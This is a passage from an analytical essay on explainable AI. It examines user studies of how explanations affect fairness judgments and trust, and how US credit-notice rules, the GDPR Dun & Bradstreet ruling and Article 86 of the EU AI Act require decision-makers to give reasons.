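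But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. Someone who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would have no bias, yet would show average differences of about 27, 20 and 14 points respectively. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but the decline they found is almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. They also simulated the recommendations and filled the charts with random numbers, so there was no model for the charts to describe faithfully.

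Explanations also affect how fair people feel a decision was. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Deck and colleagues cite one study in which people's judgments depended mostly on whether the outcome was good for them, and another in which explanations made decisions seem fairer even when the researchers had presented the model as unfair. They suggest that researchers should often aim for people to regard a system as fair only if it is.

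### Equal outcomes from unequal reasoning

Explanations can also reveal unfairness that doesn't show in a model's outcomes. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that a model can meet every standard outcome criterion while its reasoning treats groups differently, which they call procedural bias. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and gives more weight to the other's income.

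Suppose a loan model scores applicants in one group as twice their income minus their debt, and applicants in the other as their income minus twice their debt. It approves anyone who scores above zero. If an applicant from each group has an income of 5 and a debt of 2, they score 8 and 1, so the model approves both. If everyone who applies resembles them, the approval rates and error rates are the same for both groups. But if both debts rise to 3, the scores become 7 and −1, and the model rejects only the second applicant. An accurate explanation would reveal that the model treats the groups differently, which past decisions would not have shown.

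Popoola and Sheppard turn this into a general condition:

P(explanation | relevant features, group a) = P(explanation | relevant features, group b)

The explanations given to people who are alike in every relevant respect should not depend on their group. Neither the group nor a proxy for it counts as a relevant feature. The lender meets this condition if the repayment record is a relevant feature, because everyone with a clean record gets the same explanation, but fails it if the record is a proxy for the district. Someone has to decide whether the record is a relevant feature or a proxy, and people who disagree about the lender disagree about that decision.

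A difference between explanations may also come from the explanation method rather than the model. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that LIME and SHAP can be less accurate for minority groups. Even accurate explanations can differ between groups. For example, the conditional Shapley value of a clean record is 0.35 in District A and 0.65 elsewhere, though the rule treats both applicants alike. Anyone using explanations as evidence of procedural bias therefore first needs to know what the explanations describe and how faithful they are, which supports the weak separation thesis.

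Popoola and Sheppard also propose five requirements for a fair explanation system. The table applies them to the lender, assuming it tells each applicant whether their record was clean and that this was the reason for the decision.

| Requirement | The lender |
|---|---|
| Similar people face the same criteria | Passes, if the record is a relevant feature |
| An explanation stays the same when only the person's group changes | Passes, because changing the address alone changes nothing |
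| The overall mix of explanations is the same for each group | Fails, because 80% of applicants in District A have clean records and only 20% elsewhere do |
| Acting on an explanation costs each group about the same | Depends on how hard it is to build a clean record in each place |
| Each group can understand and use its explanations equally well | Depends on the applicants, and no existing metric measures it |

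To meet the third requirement, the lender would have to change whom it approves or give some people false reasons. Explaining its decisions better would not be enough, because accurate reasons will differ as much as the records do. The requirement therefore has much the same effect as demographic parity and needs the same kind of moral defence. The last two requirements concern what applicants can do with an explanation. Studying the model alone cannot establish this, so these requirements support the critics of separation.

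### Does explaining have moral worth?

So far, explanations have served as evidence about whether decisions are fair. But a person might deserve an explanation even when the decision is fair. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) use an argument based on reciprocity, drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, to defend the view that explaining is morally important.

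When the owner of a small business asks a bank employee to judge her application on its merits, she appeals to a duty that would also bind her if they changed places. Brand and Nannini think that all moral duties have this form, which requires both people to be able to imagine changing places and to share reasons. An AI system can do neither, so it cannot take the employee's place in the relationship. If the employee approves a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, the only reason the employee can give is that it came from the AI. Brand and Nannini say that the employee is then acting as an instrument of the system. An explanation lets the employee consider the system's reasons and either adopt them or reject the recommendation.

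Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that explanations have moral worth of their own. Brand and Nannini call the value of explanations "instrumental" and write that XAI does not itself have "normative character". In their view, an explanation is valuable because it helps people act for reasons they understand, and it can do this only if it is truthful. Fidelity is therefore a condition of the moral value, which defenders of separation will welcome.

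An employee also needs less than the argument implies. If a model has predicted repayment correctly for many years, its record is a better reason to follow it than "the AI said so". We rely on weather forecasts in the same way. But the applicant can't learn anything about her own case from that record, and she may reasonably want more than an assurance that the model is usually right.

Understanding a model's reasons doesn't guarantee that people will judge them well, either. An employee could learn that a model rejects everyone outside District A, approve, and adopt the policy herself. She would understand her reasons and still treat applicants unjustly. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that people can also follow a biased model less deliberately, since explanations made them more likely to go along with biased predictions.

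There may be a more direct link between explaining and fairness. Deck and colleagues distinguish informational fairness, which concerns what people are told about a decision, from the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure. If people are entitled to adequate information, giving a rejected applicant a truthful explanation she can understand is part of treating her fairly. The explanation may also help her contest the decision, but it would not make an unjust rejection just. Even if the rejection were fair, refusing to explain it could still wrong her.

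### Who thinks to ask about districts

Under the separation thesis, it is a mistake to infer that a decision is fair because someone has explained it, as the participant in Dodge and colleagues' experiment did. It is also a mistake to infer from the 60-point gap that the lender's explanation is false, or to infer that a model is unfair because an explanation mentions someone's group.

A true explanation can end an inquiry too early. A rejected woman who lives outside District A might hear that her district played no part and drop her complaint. She would be right about the rule, but she would not know that the lender approves applicants from District A at four times the rate of other applicants. A defender of separation can say that someone should also calculate the approval rates and tell her, but the lender never collects applicants' districts, so the gap will be found only if someone already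 suspects that districts matter and looks for the data. An explanation of the model's inputs and outputs would not prompt anyone to do that.

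## Do faithful explanations lead people to trust the right models?

The rejected woman who drops her complaint trusts the lender because of a true explanation. If cases like hers are rare, and faithful explanations usually lead people to trust good models and doubt bad ones, the separation thesis does users little harm. Researchers can focus on describing models accurately and expect well-placed trust to follow. But people may respond mainly to something other than fidelity, such as whether an explanation agrees with what they already believe. In that case, a high fidelity score would poorly predict what a doctor or loan officer does after reading the explanation.

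### What makes trust warranted

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something people do. A loan officer relies on a model without trusting it if she follows its recommendations only because her manager insists. Neither reliance nor trust shows that a model is trustworthy.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) say that people trust an AI model when they believe it will keep to some "contract" and accept that they could lose something if it doesn't. A loan officer wants the borrowers the model approves to repay, while an applicant wants the model not to reject people who would have repaid. The same model could therefore deserve the officer's trust but not the applicant's.

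*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. A clerk who trusts every model will sometimes trust a good one, but her trust isn't warranted, because she would trust a worse one just as much.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues think people can gain warranted trust by observing a model's behaviour or by understanding its reasoning. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, but more often for some groups than for others. Suppose it predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants in District A and 10% of those elsewhere, with equal numbers in each group. An explanation that revealed this pattern would not improve the model, but a loan officer would know when to follow the model's predictions. She could also find the pattern by comparing predictions with repayments, a comparison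 she would need to make anyway. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while observing a model's behaviour is both.

### Butterflies and chest x-rays

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people respond to an explanation's faithfulness or to its alignment with what they already know. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on whether to recommend or reject image-recognition models.

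Participants first classified each image themselves. They then saw an explanation, which was a highlighted region of the image with a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. The researchers had invented the models and the explanations. The highlighted region was either relevant or irrelevant, and the score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. The researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate and that each image involved a different model.

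The study had three tasks. The researchers taught only the students how to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and taught both groups how to tell monarchs from viceroys. They taught nobody how to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an x-ray, since the doctors already knew. For each task, they analysed only the experts who had classified all four images correctly and the laypeople who had got all four wrong.

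Answers ran from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table gives the average change in a person's answer.

| Group and task | Relevant region instead of irrelevant, high score | Relevant region instead of irrelevant, low score | High score instead of low, relevant region | High score instead of low, irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert students, butterfly sex | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
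| Two expert groups, butterfly species | 1.63 and 1.25 | 1.47 and 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.3 | −0.11 and 0 |
| Expert doctors, x-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Lay doctors, butterfly sex | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Lay students, x-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Experts were much more willing to recommend a model when the explanation highlighted the relevant region, and all eight of these differences were statistically significant. The faithfulness score made no significant difference to them. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, and it came from the butterfly task. (The paper gives its threshold for significance as 0.0001, but the calculation it describes, 0.05 divided by 36, gives about 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.)

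Doctors have good reason to reject a model when a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of an x-ray, so some of what they did was sensible. But when the faithfulness score was low, the explanation was almost no guide to the model, so the highlighted region should not have affected their answers. Their answers still rose by 1.11 points when the region was relevant, about 60% of the rise with a high score. One participant reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful explanation cannot show.

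A high faithfulness score means only that the explanation describes the model well. Someone who cannot tell whether the highlighted region is relevant has learned nothing about whether the model is good, so the score does not justify trusting the model more. Han and colleagues nonetheless say that laypeople "correctly" focus on faithfulness.

The samples were small, and since the models were imaginary, there was no fact about which ones deserved trust. The experiment also made faithfulness unusually easy to notice by printing a score, which real explanations rarely include, and the researchers explained beforehand how to read it. It is worrying that experts still largely ignored the score.

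Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits its recipient's mental model, their existing picture of how things work. They also warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice simply because the explanation doesn't conflict with that picture. The experts' behavior in this experiment suggests that explanations that are good by this definition could easily lead people to follow flawed advice.

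### More confidence without more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley values, including the marginal and conditional ones. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews, each time deciding whether a case, such as a card payment, loan application or pregnancy, was a risk. They saw the model's risk score and, except in a comparison condition, a chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. The explanations differed only in the definition used to calculate those values.

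None of the eight definitions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and chance could account for all of these differences. The study could have missed a modest benefit, since the uncertainty range for the best result is about 0.8 to 1.7. But three definitions, including the conditional one, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. According to the paper's summary, explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but for one definition the increase was only 2%.

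The researchers also calculated model-based measures of the explanations, such as how quickly the model became uncertain when they deleted the features given the most credit. The definition that did best on this deletion test was the one participants found most confusing. None of the measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence ratings, and explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence.

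The paper concludes that such measures are "decoupled" from usefulness in making decisions. That claim goes beyond its evidence, because the researchers tested whether the measures predicted clarity and confidence, not accuracy. Someone who defends studying these topics separately could also say that nobody should expect a fidelity test to predict whether people find a chart clear. But the study provides no evidence that more faithful charts lead to better decisions.

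Another experiment from the same month, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found a similar pattern. Participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing the AI's answers and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Many people may therefore have been rejecting good advice, and the explanations did not correct this.

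### Explanations of answers that people can't check

Overreliance is the more familiar worry. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines it as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but not check the answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

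The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the model's answer. The other groups also saw either its reasoning trace (the text it produced while working on the problem), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The figures for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy rates in the paper.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
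|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by five. Full reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as two-sided arguments did. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%.

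Each condition had so few people that differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that none of the explanations reliably kept people from accepting wrong answers, since they accepted nearly half of them even in the best condition.

The experiment did not vary faithfulness, and its authors doubt that reasoning traces faithfully describe how a model reaches its answer. But they cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones. Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

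### Reading a motive into a model

People can also form a false belief from an accurate but incomplete explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that when people explain behaviour, they describe its causes and also attribute beliefs and intentions to whoever did it, as in "She drank the water because she was thirsty". People do the same with models. If a program always translates "doctor" with masculine forms, they may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

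Jacovi and Goldberg's main case is a system in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor decides using only those words. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else. Suppose the system judges a review of a film about the history of Iran, and the reviewer was disappointed only that the film was so short. The selector has learned that the word "Iran" tends to go with bad reviews, but it passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor calls the review negative. Readers will think the system responded to the reviewer's disappointment, but the result would have been different if the film had been about Hawaii.

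The highlighting could even work as a code, with words near the start meaning "positive" and words near the end meaning "negative". To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to predict a system's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For film reviews with two possible verdicts, it was correct 54% of the time for one system and 69% for another, compared with 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove the systems used the positions.

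A defender of separation can rightly reply that, in the film example, "disappointed" is faithful to the predictor but not to the whole system, and that a faithful account of the whole system would mention "Iran". But any short account of a large model leaves things out, and readers fill the gaps with the reasons a person would have had. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations to be "aligned" as well as faithful, so that the reasons people infer match what the system does.

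They propose that the system first decide using the whole text, then pick out words that would lead to the same decision on their own. This prevents the selector from controlling the decision. But "disappointed" might pass the test even if "Iran" had mattered more, so readers would still need to know that the highlighted words support the decision and may not have caused it.

### When someone can check the output

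Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that the value of an explanation depends on whether people can check the output without it. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, so a doctor doesn't need an explanation to stay in control of the diagnosis. In chess, the result of the game helps show whether a move was good. Explanations can still help people learn in these cases. An unexpected feature of cancerous moles might suggest new research, and understanding the idea behind a move might make someone a better player.

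Nobody can check in this way whether a hiring model has chosen the best candidate. Even if the person does well, someone it rejected might have done better. Robbins says the same of a refused loan. People have most reason to want an explanation in these cases, but he thinks post-hoc methods can't give them the one they need. In his view, we can't judge a method's translation of a model's patterns into human terms, just as we can't judge a translation from a language we don't know. Even if an explanation doesn't mention race, the model may still use a combination of features that stands in for it. Robbins concludes that these explanations have no ethical value, and that people who need to know the reasons for a decision should avoid opaque models.

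His argument about moles covers only those the model flags. If the model classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor may send the patient home without a biopsy. An explanation showing that the model relied on a shadow would give the doctor a reason to look again. The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic. We can change a model's inputs and see whether it behaves as the explanation predicts, although the choice of test depends on what we want to know.

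Robbins is right about these stand-ins, but a loan officer has a good reason to reject a model's recommendation if a faithful explanation shows that the model relied on race. Explanations may therefore be better at giving people reasons to distrust a model than reasons to trust it.

Whether an output can be checked also depends on who is checking it. Palod and colleagues used exam problems with known answers, but the participants had no way to find those answers.

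### Trust between doctors and patients

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, review what philosophers have written about explanation and trust in medicine. They disagree with Alex John London's view that accuracy should come before explanation because doctors often succeed without knowing why a treatment works. In their account, reliance comes from past performance, while trust concerns how another person will act and means knowingly accepting a risk. A patient trusts her doctor to look after her interests, and the doctor needs good reasons for using a model on her behalf.

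They argue that neither accuracy nor fidelity is enough to establish this trust. Explanations in medicine should suit their audience and help doctors decide what to change, and researchers should test whether explanations improve or distort trust. Mattioli and Pelillo criticise a breast cancer system whose heatmaps show where a model found evidence but not why that area matters. They prefer a system that alters a chest x-ray just enough for the model to change its diagnosis of pneumonia.

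The altered x-ray does not fully meet Mattioli and Pelillo's own first requirement, because it shows what would change the model's output, not what would make the patient better. The study behind it measured trust among people who were not medical experts, so it can't establish how doctors would respond. Mattioli and Pelillo also acknowledge that they have not systematically evaluated existing methods. Their most useful point for the separation thesis is that researchers have to measure an explanation's effect on trust directly and can't infer it from the model's accuracy or the explanation's fidelity.

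### A fault of presentation or training?

Someone who thinks explanations can be studied separately can accept all of these findings and reply that people only need clearer explanations or training in how to read them. Han and colleagues conclude much the same from their own experiment, and want to educate users and develop simpler measures of faithfulness.

Explanations can help people decide when to rely on an AI, but people may also follow wrong advice that comes with an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people sometimes chose correctly at first and then received a wrong suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion came with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI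 switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. But experience did not protect people reliably, because the experienced group switched to the wrong answer 59.0% of the time when the explanation was a bar chart. These figures are descriptive, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Changing the format of an explanation doesn't always help. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations in pictures, rules and ordinary language with 213 people. Trust rose with all three, with no significant difference between them.

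Another remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. Afroogh and colleagues, for example, suggest asking them, "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, such measures can reduce overreliance but take more effort. If they work equally well with faithful and unfaithful explanations, the improvement comes from the extra thought, not from fidelity.

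To decide between the defender and the critics, an experiment would have to vary whether a model deserves trust, whether the explanation is faithful, and how much training people receive. Researchers could measure how much more often people follow the good model than the bad one. If training makes that gap wider with faithful explanations than with unfaithful ones, the defender is right that people mainly needed help reading them. If the gap is the same with both kinds of explanation even after thorough training, people are responding to something other than fidelity. None of the experiments above tested this. Han and colleagues came closest. Their experts disregarded the faithfulness score despite instructions on how to read it, but brief instructions are a weak test of what training can do.

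Training may also work only for some professions and explanation formats, for example for radiologists with heatmaps but not for loan officers with bar charts. If so, a hospital or bank would have to test each kind of explanation on its own staff rather than rely on a fidelity score.

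## What legal duties to explain require

In the United States and the European Union, people have a legal right to reasons for some decisions, including some made by banks. One requirement is descriptive: the reasons must be the real ones. The other depends on the person who receives them, who must be able to understand the reasons or use them to challenge the decision. The strong version of the separation thesis would fit a law that required only accuracy, but neither version would fit a law that accepted any reassuring story.

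### Why the lender said no

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop creditors from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, age and other characteristics, and gave applicants who were refused credit a right to know why. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains the "specific reasons" for the refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives examples such as a recent change of job or too much existing debt. Congress thought applicants would benefit more from learning such reasons than from hearing only that they had not met a creditor's standards.

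Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* in Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a creditor normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state its principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. That is true of everyone a scoring model rejects, so she would learn nothing about her own case.

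The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, is mostly about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor cannot leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, the notice must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. Giving a more plausible reason instead would break the rule, so Regulation B puts fidelity ahead of plausibility.

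The rules do less to ensure that the applicant can use the reasons. A creditor may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. It can choose how many reasons to give, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender with one rule could comply by writing "repayment record" on the rejected woman's notice. It would not have to tell her what record would have been good enough, or that four in five of the people it approves live in District A.

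The duty also covers the whole decision, of which the model may be only one part. Suppose an applicant passes the scoring stage, but a loan officer then turns her down because she has just changed jobs. The notice must give the officer's reason. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would not supply it, because the model did not reject her.

Similarly, a lender may rely on a credit score that another company calculated. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is among them. This list explains only the score, so the lender still has to give its own reasons for refusing the loan.

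### Does a complex model change the duty?

According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that creditors using complex algorithms still had to meet the notice requirements. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) said that creditors using AI could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate or too vague.

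The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Mondaq's *CFPB withdraws dozens of guidance documents as part of deregulatory push* reports that the bureau did so to reduce compliance burdens, avoid overlap with other agencies, and remove guidance that allegedly went beyond the law.

The duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation, neither of which makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The instructions for the sample forms also still cover the checklist problem. In the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reposts, a creditor that ticks the closest reason on the form does not comply if it actually used a different factor. A bank that uses a neural network therefore has less guidance on how to meet the same duty.

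Colorado will require more. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there must show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This would help someone whose file wrongly records a missed payment, but it would not by itself tell her which of the data mattered to the decision.

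### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that it was.

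A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her little, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit was good, which didn't explain the refusal. It argued that the remaining information was a trade secret.

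The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. They connected this right with the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision, which people can hardly use if they don't know how the decision was made.

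The ruling on formulas is a clear legal rejection of the strong separation thesis. No explanation can be more faithful to a model than the model's own formula, yet the court considered a complex formula inadequate. (The lender with one rule would have no difficulty here, since "We approve everyone with a clean repayment record" is both the complete formula and easy to understand.)

But a clear and convincing explanation would not satisfy the court either, unless it described what the firm had actually done. Under the ruling, a firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person should receive. This procedure is meant to balance the firm's rights against the person's, but it also lets an outsider compare the explanation with the system. Lipton had asked how anyone could prove that such an explanation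 was correct and not merely appeasing. An official with access to the model is better placed to do this than CK was, though the official may lack the skill or the time.

### The right to ask under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is mainly about providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) criticise the Act for paying too little attention to end-users. They studied a system that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care, to help coordinators decide whom to move when beds run out. If the system counts as high-risk, its provider must make it clear enough for the hospital to interpret the predictions, and the hospital must assign trained people to oversee it. Hummel and colleagues think XAI can help with both tasks, but that compliance also requires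 things like risk management and legal assessment.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

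The right in Article 86 applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, except critical infrastructure. The list includes hiring and credit scoring, so Nora, the rejected job applicant, could ask the company for an explanation. A patient could not use Article 86 if the hospital's system were high-risk only because it was part of a medical device, because the act covers those systems separately. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when a person decides with the help of an AI system.

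The original starting date was 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of the postponed duties, so Nora might argue that it applies already. But the article applies only if the company's system counts as high-risk under the act, and her claim would be much safer from 2 December 2027.

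The table sorts the main requirements of the three duties.

| Duty | Descriptive requirements | Requirements relative to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Give the principal reasons, from factors actually considered or scored | Be specific |
| GDPR, as the court reads it | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Be concise and intelligible, so that the person can contest the decision |
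| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Be clear and meaningful |

Article 86 does not mention accuracy, but an invented account would not give the main elements of the decision that the deployer took.

### The case against a right to explanation

Even if the duties are clear, explanations of models may be unable to do what the law wants from reasons. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, make this argument by asking why the law has people give reasons at all. They find four purposes:

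- Officials who must defend a decision tend to make it more carefully and justly.
- People who know the reasons for a decision can challenge it.
- Giving reasons treats both the person who decides and the person affected as autonomous.
- Reasons make people more willing to accept the decision-maker's authority.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of models fail at the first three. A judge who has to write down her reasons may slow down and think about what her colleagues will say, but an algorithm does neither. A layperson can't base an appeal on a SHAP chart, which gives even an expert only a clue to investigate. A machine has no autonomy to express by giving reasons, and it is doubtful whether its explanation can show respect for anyone else's autonomy.

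Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think explanations do serve the last purpose, and this worries them most. Language models can write convincing explanations of wrong answers. A lender and a refused applicant also have opposing interests, so the lender may prefer an explanation that discourages the applicant from complaining. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, but acknowledge that they have no alternative.

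The argument about better decisions is weak against all three duties, because they fall on organisations that people run. The lender that decides by district would have to write "district" on every refusal notice, which gives its managers a good reason to change the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence the people who design or use a model, but they suspect that the effect is small. They present no evidence of its size. Their argument is especially weak against Article 86, because a loan officer or recruiter may make the final decision and would then have to think about how to explain it.

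Their doubts about challenging decisions are more serious. A notice that says "delinquent credit obligations" is much easier to use than a SHAP chart, because the applicant can compare it with her own records. But if the lender used a post-hoc method to find that reason and the method was wrong, the notice would be easy to understand but false, and the applicant would have no way of knowing. Regulation B prohibits such a notice but doesn't give lenders a reliable way to find the principal reasons for a large neural network's decision. A lender that can't find them has a legal reason to use a simpler model.

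There is also a real danger that companies might use explanations to persuade applicants, but the duties don't require them to. None of the three duties treats an applicant's acceptance as a sign that an explanation is good. The US rule about the age of a car could easily make the applicant less willing to accept the decision.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right that explanations given under these duties provide much less than a judge's reasons. They say legal reason-giving includes justification as well as explanation. A US creditor does not have to justify its rule, so a lawful notice can leave an applicant with little to argue against.

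### Refutation or a second standard?

The three duties count against the strong separation thesis, at least as an account of what people owe one another. "Your score was too low" may be true, and a complex formula may be a complete description of the model, but neither is legally sufficient. A defender of the thesis can reply that laws do not decide what an explanation is. If a law requires medicine labels to be legible, chemistry does not become a study of legibility. This is a fair reply from someone who only studies models, but not from a researcher who says that a method will help banks comply with the law.

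The weak thesis still holds, because the law keeps the first standard and adds a second. A creditor can't make up for an inaccurate reason by making it easier to understand. But the two standards are not fully independent. The words "principal" and "main" require someone to choose among true reasons, and that choice depends partly on what the notice is for, as the bank's procedure for credit notices showed.

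A recent change to Regulation B shows how far the law can separate the accuracy of reasons from fairness. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 the CFPB eliminated the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discriminatory because of its effect on a protected group. The new official comment, quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), allows neutral criteria unless they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic.

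Suppose most people in District A are white and most applicants from elsewhere are Black. Before July, the rejected woman might have used the 60-point gap in approval rates to argue that the lender's rule violated Regulation B. Now she would also need evidence of intent. Her notice would give "repayment record" as the reason in either case, and would be equally accurate, because Cooley does not list the duty to give reasons among the three changes. But the notice is less useful to her now because she has fewer ways to challenge the rule it identifies.
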